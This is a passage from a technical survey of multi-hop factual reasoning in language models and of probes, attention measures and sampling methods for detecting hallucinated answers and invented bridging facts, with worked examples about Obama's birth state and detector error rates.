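In a related test, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The harder questions used a slightly different mix of facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Both models can look up two facts separately and combine them, but they have much more trouble using the result to look up another fact. Wang and colleagues' small transformers were similarly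 better at comparing two ages than at chaining two facts.

Models chain facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), the revised version of Balesni and colleagues' paper, found this using fictional facts. Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly when the prompt included a lookup table for every hop and repeated the tables and question.

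*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (Subramani, September 2026) reported another large improvement. Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop questions, gave each one at least 20 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and told them to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

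Four of the questions form a series of increasing length. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport bears, and the questions describe the city more and more indirectly:

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
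| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani thinks Astra could be skipping some of the steps, but that this is unlikely for most of the questions. Guessing is easier here than with Tesla's age, because most surnames have between four and eight letters. A model that guessed evenly among those five numbers would be right 20% of the time, so Astra's score on the longest question is not good evidence that it completed the chain. Its scores on the other three are much harder to explain by guessing. But each score comes from repeated attempts at a single question, so it is weak evidence of how Astra would do on other questions of the same length.

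One possible explanation is that Astra passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once, a rumour that Raschka discussed the same month in *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and...*. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. This is also why reusing layers helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI has attributed the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence rather than to looping, but Subramani objects that this doesn't identify a mechanism.

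### How much a right answer reveals

How far a right answer supports the claim that a model knew the bridging fact depends on how well the model chains facts and how often shortcuts work. Suppose a model knows half of the bridging facts in a set and all of the second-hop facts. When it knows both facts, it chains them successfully at the best rates measured on SOCRATES, 80% for countries and 5% for years. Suppose also that a shortcut works on a fixed share of questions, whether or not the model knows the bridging fact. After a right answer, the chance that the model knows the bridging fact rises from 50% to:

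| Bridge entity | If shortcuts work on 30% of questions | If shortcuts work on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 74% | 94% |
| Year | 53% | 66% |

When the bridging fact is a year and shortcuts are common, a right answer is almost no evidence that the model used that fact. Reducing shortcuts makes right answers much better evidence when the bridge is a country, but it helps less when the bridge is a year, because the model successfully chains through a year about as rarely as it makes a lucky guess.

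The chance that the model successfully chained the facts is lower still. If shortcuts work on 30% of questions, a right answer has a 69% chance of having come from chaining for countries and an 8% chance for years. Usually, when the model knows the relevant year and answers correctly, it would have got the answer some other way.

In real models, having a shortcut is probably correlated with having stored the bridging fact, whereas this example assumes the two are independent. A famous subject appears in more texts, so a model is more likely to have stored facts about it and to have linked it directly to the answer. A right answer about a famous subject may therefore be a fair sign that the model has stored the bridging fact, even if it answered without using that fact.

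The two routes can also operate at once. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. When both paths support the same answer, removing the bridge entity may not change the output, even if it normally contributes. If removing it changes the output a lot, the bridge entity matters, but there could still be a shortcut too weak to give the answer alone. The model may therefore reach some right answers by relying only partly on the bridging fact.

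Suppose researchers building a detector of invented bridging facts label a bridging fact as known whenever the model gets the two-hop answer right. Many of the labels will be wrong, and in the example with years and common shortcuts, 47% would be. Asking the model the first-hop question directly gives better labels, although some right answers will still be guesses, as with the footballer's country of birth.

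## What internal detectors of error measure

Researchers have mostly built error detectors for questions about a single fact. Some detectors work well enough that their designers concluded that a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is true. However, later studies suggest that the detectors mostly measure whether the model is drawing on stored associations with the question's subject.

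### Reading the attention, the subject and the answer

When a model recalls a fact, it adds information about the subject to the subject's hidden state, then uses attention to move the answer to the final token. Researchers have tried to detect errors at several points in this process.

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, used the attention. They treat a question as a set of constraints on the answer. Asking for the year Kobe Bryant was born sets one constraint, the player. Asking for a film by a given director that won a given award sets two. Their detector, SAT Probe, takes the attention that the final token pays to a constraint's tokens, in every head of every layer, and combines the values into one probability:

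$$P(\text{constraint met}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h} A_{\ell,h} + b\Big)$$

Here *A* is the attention weight of head *h* in layer *ℓ*. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If a question has two constraints, the detector multiplies their probabilities.

On more than 40,000 prompts, three Llama 2 models tended to pay more attention to the constraints when they answered correctly. But SAT Probe did no better overall than the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and it was often slightly worse on questions with one constraint. Combining the two usually worked best because they made different mistakes. For example, the model was sometimes confident and wrong while paying almost no attention to the subject. In other cases it attended to the subject and was still wrong, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge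 that attention does not explain every failure.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used a probe called KEEN to predict what share of questions about a subject a model would answer correctly, before the model had seen any of them. They gave the model a neutral phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon" and took the hidden state at the last token of the name, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. Across six models, KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on articles about certain subjects raised KEEN's scores for those subjects, so the probe seems to respond to what a model has learned about a subject and not just to the subject's fame.

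The probe's score applies to the subject as a whole. Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly (67%), so even a perfect probe would give all 12 a score of 0.67, including the four the model got wrong.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) placed probes at the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". On trivia questions, a probe at the last of these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 in Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the response. The best measure based on the model's outputs reached 0.75. The gap between the probe and the best output measure was smaller in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where they reached 0.83 and 0.79.

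Orgad and colleagues concluded that hidden states contain much more information about truthfulness than researchers had recognized. But their probes worked on new datasets only when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes did no better than measures based on the model's outputs. This is evidence against a universal signal of truth.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

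In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested versions of all three detectors. They suspected that the results depend on how a wrong answer arises. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston might give Portland as her birthplace, which is an unassociated hallucination. If it gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the error is probably an associated hallucination, because his name and that city often occur together.

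To separate the two kinds, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each of the 12,293 prompts, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{m(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t q(t)\log\frac{q(t)}{m(t)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

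Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each next token *t* before and after blocking. The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing, and its maximum is log 2, about 0.69, if the two distributions share no tokens.

The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, and the rest counted as unassociated. The unassociated group may therefore include some errors that draw on real associations. If the average were 0.30, for example, an error with a divergence of 0.28 would count as unassociated, although it depends on the subject almost as much as a typical correct answer does. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

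Cheang and colleagues then trained and tested each detector on correct answers and one kind of error at a time. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Final token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
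| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five methods detected unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On associated errors, their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, and the two methods that don't use internal states were no better than guessing. The results for Mistral followed the same pattern.

The hidden states help explain the difference. When Llama made unassociated errors, its final-token states were fairly similar across prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25, as we would expect if the relation words determine most of the answer. For correct answers and associated errors, the similarity fell to about 0.2, because each subject added its own information. The model's output was also more concentrated on a few tokens in these two groups. In the earlier example with made-up votes, the guess about the invented town of Velmora resembles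 an unassociated error, and the wrong birthplace for the physicist resembles an associated one.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. But an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, and the final token's state contains some information about associated errors that the answer's probability does not.

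A better detector might also find more errors. The final-token probe used the last layer at the end of the prompt, before the model had written its answer. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the tokens of the answer, often in middle to later layers. Their results do not separate the two kinds of error, so it is unclear how much using those tokens and layers would help detect associated errors.

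### Whether the labels decide the result

The experiment is partly circular because errors are classed as associated only if they depend heavily on attention to the subject. A detector based on that attention unsurprisingly finds associated errors and misses unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their attention intervention, but reply that two other interventions independently confirm the result. When they corrupted the hidden states of the subject or of the final token, the output changed a lot for both correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors. This answers only part of the objection, because all three interventions disrupt the same path from subject to answer, so an error that is sensitive to one is likely to be sensitive to the others.

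Popularity is better evidence because it was not used to assign the labels. Among the least-viewed subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors are thus most common for well-known people, as we would expect if these errors come from associations in the training text.

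The circularity also doesn't fully explain why the detectors failed. The labels make associated errors resemble correct answers only in how much they depend on the subject. If the final token's state clearly marked false answers as false, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each kind of answer should have learned to tell them apart.

Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama to refuse instead of giving wrong answers. They trained each model to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to one kind of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 others it had answered correctly. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, while the model trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new prompts of its kind.

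The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not separate associated errors from correct answers.

### What the question alone predicts

A probe can also predict errors by detecting properties of the question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that detects only the topic will predict many of the model's errors.

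In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a prompt-only baseline to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. The baseline was built on a language model with 22.7 million parameters, which probably knew few of the facts itself. The baseline's AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

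They then removed some of the shortcuts. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, they tested the predictors on topics that did not appear in training. On Mintaka, another set, they did the same and also removed questions with only two possible answers, which are easy to guess. The last column below uses the model's confidence when it is told to answer in one word.

| Dataset | Question only | Probe on hidden states | One-word confidence |
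|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no two-way questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The probe scored 0.89 on the original ParaRel questions, but a predictor using only the question scored 0.83. On new topics, the probe fell to 0.70. It still beat the question-only predictor, so the hidden states added some information. The confidence measure, based on the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, did slightly better than the probe, even though the probe used thousands of values.

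Detectors can also exploit how a benchmark presents answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that HaluEval puts a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt, so a detector can use differences in wording that are unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

### ConfabQA and the decision to refuse

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) compared probes with stricter prompt-only baselines. Kazei wrote ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure questions, a probe could predict most errors just by detecting a recent year. One obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

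The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Kazei compared its accuracy with the best of four baselines that used features such as the question's words, length, topic and expected difficulty. The table shows the probe's gain over that baseline in percentage points. PopQA and TriviaQA are existing sets of factual questions.

| Model | Refusal or confabulation, ConfabQA | Correct or not, PopQA | Correct or not, TriviaQA |
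|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +7.4 | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.3 | not measured | not measured |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 | +24.9 | +21.3 |

In Qwen and Gemma, hidden states clearly helped predict whether the model would refuse or confabulate. They helped much less in predicting whether Qwen's answers on ConfabQA would be correct, adding 2.4 points overall and doing 2.5 points worse than the best baseline on obscure questions. Kazei suggests that this is because the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must represent that outcome at some point. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the hidden states need not represent it.

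Llama's probe, by contrast, gained more than 20 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, and most of the gain remained after Kazei removed the refusals. A Llama probe trained on one dataset also worked well on the others, which was not true for Qwen or Gemma. Kazei thinks the likely cause is training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Size is unlikely to be the reason, since Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

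Llama's result is compatible with the finding that associated errors are hard to detect. Kazei did not separate associated from unassociated errors, and if most of Llama's errors were unassociated, a signal of stored knowledge could produce a large gain.

Kazei also took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and changed the model's hidden state along the direction that separates refusals from confabulations. A change almost as large as the state itself made 97% of the replies begin like a refusal, typically with "As of". But only 30% ended as refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. Starting the reply with such words, without changing the hidden state, produced about the same share of refusals.

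Pushing in the opposite direction made the model attempt most of the questions it had refused, but 77% of those replies were wrong. Among the answers that had been correct before the push, 93% stayed correct. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, and suppressing it did not bring out hidden facts.

These experiments used small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and probes that read the model's internal state before it answers. A probe on the answer tokens might detect a stronger signal of correctness.

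### Verdicts already present in the output

Internal detectors look most impressive when compared with a model's final reply, but the reply omits much of the information in the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues showed this in September 2026 with a logic task. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and one change to each of the others made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

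A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, which looks like a striking case of hidden knowledge. But Villuri and colleagues also calculated the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers:

$$m = z(\text{yes}) - z(\text{no})$$

The model answers "yes" when the margin *m* is above zero. The margin alone, without hidden states, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model usually gave valid conclusions a higher margin than invalid ones, but all the margins were positive. Suppose valid conclusions had margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4. The model would say "yes" to both, but a threshold of 5 would separate them. Fitting a threshold to the actual margins raised the model's accuracy to 81%.

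In Qwen3-8B, the probe did only slightly better than the margin (0.989 against 0.980). A probe that beats a model's replies may therefore show only that the model's threshold is badly placed. To show that hidden states contain extra information, the probe should also beat the output probabilities.

When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, also predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could recognize from the text alone.

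These results may not apply fully to factual recall, because the tasks were artificial and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. On short maze problems, which the smallest model could partly solve, the probe outperformed the margin, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.59. A badly placed threshold also can't explain the hidden-knowledge results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

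### Asking the model, or asking it several times

Asking a model whether a statement is true is a simpler way to look for errors than reading its hidden states. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models write true sentences, change one detail to make each false, and judge both versions. One false sentence described the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey as Irish.

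GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it had to answer immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also raised the share of true sentences it wrongly rejected from about 4% to 11%. Llama 3.1 70B caught 52.4% of the false sentences without reasoning and 68.5% with it. These models are old, and the errors were introduced deliberately, so they may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Kadotani and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected errors more often when the subject was popular, so this method works best where a model has more knowledge.

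A model's confidence in its answer can also serve as a score. Orgad and colleagues asked models whether their answer was correct and measured the probability they assigned to "true". On trivia questions, this gave AUROCs of 0.74 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, about 0.1 below the best probe in the study. Cheang and colleagues did not test stated confidence, so it is unknown whether it would separate associated errors from correct answers better than hidden states do.

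They tested repeated sampling by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed. With five responses from Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Guesses tend to vary, while a strong false association produces the same answer repeatedly.

Agreement between samples can mislead, as the earlier made-up probabilities show. The chance that five independent samples all agree is about 77% for the false answer about the physicist, 24% for the true answer about Dallas and 3% for the guess about Velmora. An observer who trusted only unanimous answers would usually reject the guess about Velmora, but would accept the physicist's false birthplace more often than the truth about Dallas. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, cites work arguing that methods based on uncertainty mostly fail to detect confident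 hallucinations.

A probe may add little for the errors that sampling can catch. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple measures of difficulty did about as well as the hidden states.

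Question difficulty explained only part of the result, because the probe scored the correct one of two answers to the same question higher 74% of the time. But when Kirin already had a measure of how well several finished answers agreed, the probe did not measurably improve decisions about which questions to leave unanswered. Its remaining advantage is that it takes less computation, since it needs only the start of one response.

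### What a detector leaves unflagged

A detector that misses associated errors can still be useful, but the answers it lets through are less reliable than its overall score suggests. For example, Cheang and colleagues found that of every 100 answers Llama 3 8B gave about popular subjects, 52 were correct, 14 were associated errors and 34 were unassociated errors.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of the correct answers, 15% of the associated errors and 90% of the unassociated errors. These flag rates are assumptions, not measurements:

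| Kind of answer | Number per 100 | Assumed flag rate | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 10% | 5.2 | 46.8 |
| Associated error | 14 | 15% | 2.1 | 11.9 |
| Unassociated error | 34 | 90% | 30.6 | 3.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 37.9 | 62.1 |

The detector looks good at first, since 86% of the answers it flags are wrong. The share of wrong answers among those it does not flag is

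$$\frac{11.9 + 3.4}{62.1} \approx 25\%$$

About a quarter of the answers that pass are wrong, which is about half the original error rate of 48%. Associated errors make up 78% of the remaining errors, up from 29% of the original errors.

The assumed rates for correct answers and unassociated errors are realistic, since at one threshold the final-token probe flagged 11% of correct answers and 88% of unassociated errors. The 15% rate for associated errors is more of a guess, based on how closely those errors resemble correct answers. If that rate were 50%, the error rate among unflagged answers would fall to 18%. Flagging every unassociated error, but still only 15% of associated ones, would lower the error rate only to 20%.

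For the least popular subjects, by contrast, 5 of every 100 answers were correct, 1 was an associated error and 94 were unassociated errors. With the same assumed flag rates, the detector would flag about 85 answers, but 69% of the 15 it left unflagged would still be wrong. Nearly all of these would be unassociated errors. The detector would catch 90% of such errors, but there are so many that the 10% it missed would outnumber the correct answers.

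## Testing whether a bridging fact was known or invented

A detector that relies on a single signal can misclassify a strong false association as a well-remembered fact. Someone with access to a model's weights can run several tests on the same question and compare the results. No study appears to have done this for invented bridging facts, so any procedure has to be inferred from separate results, most of them about single facts or bridging facts the model knew.

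The closest direct test is *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions for AI agents that can search for information. In some questions, the first step has no answer, although the question asks about a later one. In others, only the last step has no answer. The agent should decline, ask for clarification or qualify its reply. The benchmark tests only this behaviour, so it can't show what a model's hidden states contain when it invents a bridge entity.

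### Five tests on two questions

The first prompt is "The capital of the state where Barack Obama was born is". The bridge entity is Hawaii and the right answer is Honolulu. Because Obama is associated with Chicago, a model might place his birth in Illinois and answer "Springfield". The second prompt replaces Obama with Brenda Johnston, the unfamiliar name from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*.

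Suppose a small model answers "Springfield" for Obama and "Salem", the capital of Oregon, for Johnston, and the observer doesn't know where either person was born. These answers are made up for illustration, as are all readings below that don't come from a named study.

The observer first asks for Obama's birth state in ten different wordings, and the model outputs Illinois nine times. For Johnston, the answers are Oregon four times, California three times, Texas twice and Ohio once. The model also outputs the right capital for each of these states, so it has the facts for the second hop.

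To check whether Oregon is just the model's usual guess, the observer can also ask about invented people. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses suitable pairs of questions, in which a fictional name of the same type replaces the real one and every other word stays the same. If the model answers "Oregon" for about 40% of invented people, its answers about Johnston are no evidence that it learned anything about her. Invented names are an imperfect control, because *HalluHard* (2026) found that models decline to answer more often when something is wholly fabricated than when it is real but obscure, so the observer should include some obscure real people as well.

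The observer can also check for shortcuts by leaving out the subject or the first relation. Passing these checks doesn't show that the model combines the two facts. Kim and colleagues found 10,059 English questions for which Llama 3.1 70B knew both facts and showed no such shortcut, but it answered only 35% of them correctly.

The second test is to decode the hidden state at "born", the last token of the phrase that describes the U.S. state. Kim and colleagues used a reading prompt that lists unrelated names with descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung), followed by a placeholder for the copied hidden state. This prompt doesn't reveal that the observer is looking for a birthplace. In the example, the output describes Illinois at six of the model's 32 layers, Hawaii at one and Ohio at none. For Johnston, it describes Oregon at two layers and California at two others.

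Illinois might appear only because the model associates it with Obama. To check, the observer can decode the end of a phrase that should not lead to a state, such as "the woman whom Barack Obama married". If Illinois appears there just as often, the original result is weak evidence that the model has identified a birth state.

The third test is to read the recognition features at the last token of each name. In the example, the known-name feature is active for Obama and the unknown-name feature for Johnston. The length of the hidden state may also help a little. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, Cheang and colleagues found that subjects' hidden states, compared with those for correct answers, were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors and about the same length for associated errors.

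Reading these features at "born" would probably add little, since Illinois and Oregon are both familiar names.

For the fourth test, the observer blocks attention from all later tokens to the subject's name and measures how much the output probabilities change. Cheang and colleagues took their threshold from single-fact prompts, so the observer needs a new one, based on two-hop questions that the model answers correctly and whose individual facts it knows. Suppose this threshold is a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.30. The Obama prompt scores 0.41, which is above the threshold. The Johnston prompt scores only 0.08, so the model would have given much the same answer to that question whoever it named.

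The last test swaps the bridge entity. The observer replaces the state at "born", in the early to middle layers, with the model's state for "Texas" in the sentence "This is about Texas". The effect is the increase in the probability of the new state's capital:

$$S = P_{\text{Texas inserted}}(\text{Austin}) - P_{\text{normal}}(\text{Austin})$$

In the example, both answers change to Austin. To see whether "Springfield" depended on Illinois, the observer should also insert something that isn't a state, such as a fruit, and check whether "Springfield" becomes less likely.

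A failed swap is weaker evidence, because the second hop often fails even with the correct bridge entity. When Shi inserted the correct entity into three unmodified models, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose only from 43–51% to 57–68%.

### What each state should look like

The table lists the predicted result of each test for each of the four states that can underlie an answer. Nobody has measured these results on a set of invented bridge entities.

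| Test | Known and used | Known but not used | Guessed | Wrong association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the first hop alone | Same state in most wordings, and it is right | Same state in most wordings, and it is right | Answers vary, or match those for invented people | Same state in most wordings, but it is wrong |
| Decode the phrase | Usually the right state | Right state is faint or missing | A guessed state, several states or none | Usually the wrong state |
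| Read recognition features at the name | Known | Known | Unknown, unless the person is famous | Known |
| Block attention to the subject | Large change | Large change if the shortcut starts from the subject | Small change | Large change |
| Insert another state | Answer follows | Answer may stay the same | Answer follows if the guess went through a state | Answer follows |

The tests work best on Johnston. The birth state the model gives for her changes with the wording of the question, her name is unfamiliar to the model, and the answer hardly depends on who she is. Each of these results has other possible explanations, but together they are strong evidence that the model guessed.

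The tests should also help identify a bridging fact that the model knows but doesn't use. If the model had answered "Honolulu", it might have gone directly from Obama to the city where he was born. Hawaii would then be faint or missing at "born", and inserting Texas might leave the answer unchanged. This may be common, since *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that correct two-hop answers on two datasets reflected a direct link from subject to answer. But a strong insertion could override such a link, so a changed answer doesn't rule one out.

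### A wrong bridge entity that passes every test

The tests don't detect the model's error about the state where Obama was born. The model consistently gives Illinois, Illinois is decodable in the right place, the name is familiar, the answer depends on the state, and swapping in another state changes the answer. A model that correctly retrieved Hawaii and used it to answer "Honolulu" would show the same pattern. The two columns in the table differ only in whether the state is correct, which the observer has to find out from another source. The swap tests only whether the model uses the state, not whether Obama was born there.

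A guess based on the name can also look like a wrong association, as with the obscure footballer whose name sounds Japanese. Blocking attention to the name would change the output a lot, even though the model has no information about the person. Invented Japanese names would be a better control here than invented names in general.

The tests are still useful in the Obama example because they identify the claim to check. The answer "Springfield" alone could result from a wrong birthplace, a wrong capital or a failure to combine two correct facts. Once the observer finds that the model used Illinois as Obama's birthplace, a biography is enough to show that this bridging fact is false.

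A direct test of the procedure would need bridging facts whose status is certain. Researchers could create these by training a model on text about invented people. The text would give the birth state of some people, give only a state where others worked, and omit the rest. Questions about the capital of each person's birth state should then produce known, wrongly associated and guessed bridge entities, respectively. But models chain newly trained facts poorly, so the training might have to include two-hop examples or store the facts in a form that the second hop can use.

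### When the model writes the bridge entity

Many models now write out their reasoning. If a model writes "Obama was born in Illinois, so the capital is Springfield", the observer can read the bridge entity, Illinois, directly. But the model may have used a different bridge entity when it answered without writing any steps.

The clearest example is Shi's fine-tuned models, which stated the new fact but often used the old one for the second hop. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the typical relative squared distance between the bridge state and the new entity rose from 0.70 to 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning. In one question, the new bridge entity was the television producer Norman Lear and the old one was the novelist John le Carré. Shi's own method brought the state closer to Lear, while all the other training methods compared left it closer to le Carré, even though two of the resulting models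 answered "Norman Lear".

The observer can run the question twice and compare the results. In one run, the model answers immediately, and the observer decodes the birth state at "born". In the other, the model writes out its steps. If both runs give Illinois, the model probably relies on the same association each time, though the association may be false. If one gives Illinois and the other Hawaii, at least one is wrong, because a person has only one birth state. Disagreement is a reason to check the fact, but it doesn't show which answer, if either, is right.

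The observer can test whether the model uses the bridge entity it has written by changing "Illinois" to "Texas" in the text and letting the model continue. If it then writes "Austin", the second step depends on the state named in the text. This simpler form of the swap test doesn't require access to hidden states, only an interface that lets the user edit the start of a reply.

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly but fail when asked for the bridge entity. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B two documents for each question, sometimes in different languages. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, the bridge entity, and the second says she was chief of protocol. The researchers removed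 questions that the models they tested could answer without both documents.

Among the full questions the model answered correctly, it failed only the first sub-question 7% of the time when the question and both documents were in English, and 33% of the time when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. Grading may explain part of the increase, since a model could lose credit for giving the right name in the wrong language.

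In these cases, the model apparently used information from the first document that it couldn't give as a separate answer. The researchers deleted parts of the text and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. Its share was usually larger when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. Adding documents on similar topics also lowered the model's scores more than adding unrelated ones.

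These models read facts from documents rather than recalling them from their weights, so the 33% can't be applied to questions like the one about Obama. It does show that failing the first hop when asked separately doesn't prove that the model answered the full question without the bridging information.

If the tests suggest that a bridge entity is invented, asking the model to think again may not help. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had models pause during maths problems and ask questions about their own reasoning. A probe on the models' hidden states predicted fairly well whether the final answer would be right. But when the models received an answer to their question and rewrote the step, they were as likely to spoil correct reasoning as to repair faulty reasoning.

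### Detecting invented names in long answers

Once a model writes its reasoning, a detector can score each name as it appears. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to do this for people, places, dates, citations and similar items. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each item as supported or not. The probe gives every token *i* a score from its hidden state *h*, and the highest score within an item becomes the item's score:

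$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \text{score}(\text{item}) = \max_{i \in \text{item}} p_i$$

Taking the maximum makes sense because the error may be in a single token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The adapters are small trained additions to the model's layers. They improve detection but can change what the model writes.

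| Test set | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In long factual answers, the probe with adapters found 72% of the unsupported items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. The labels also contain errors. In a test on Wikipedia passages with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling method caught 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

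The main difficulty with testing bridging facts is that a false one may contain no invented name. In "Obama was born in Illinois", Obama and Illinois are both real, and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for such errors, although their labels sometimes cover a longer phrase when the error is not in a single name. The probes also predicted when answers to maths problems were wrong, and those have no names to invent, so the probes may detect some false relations. The study doesn't report results for associated errors separately.

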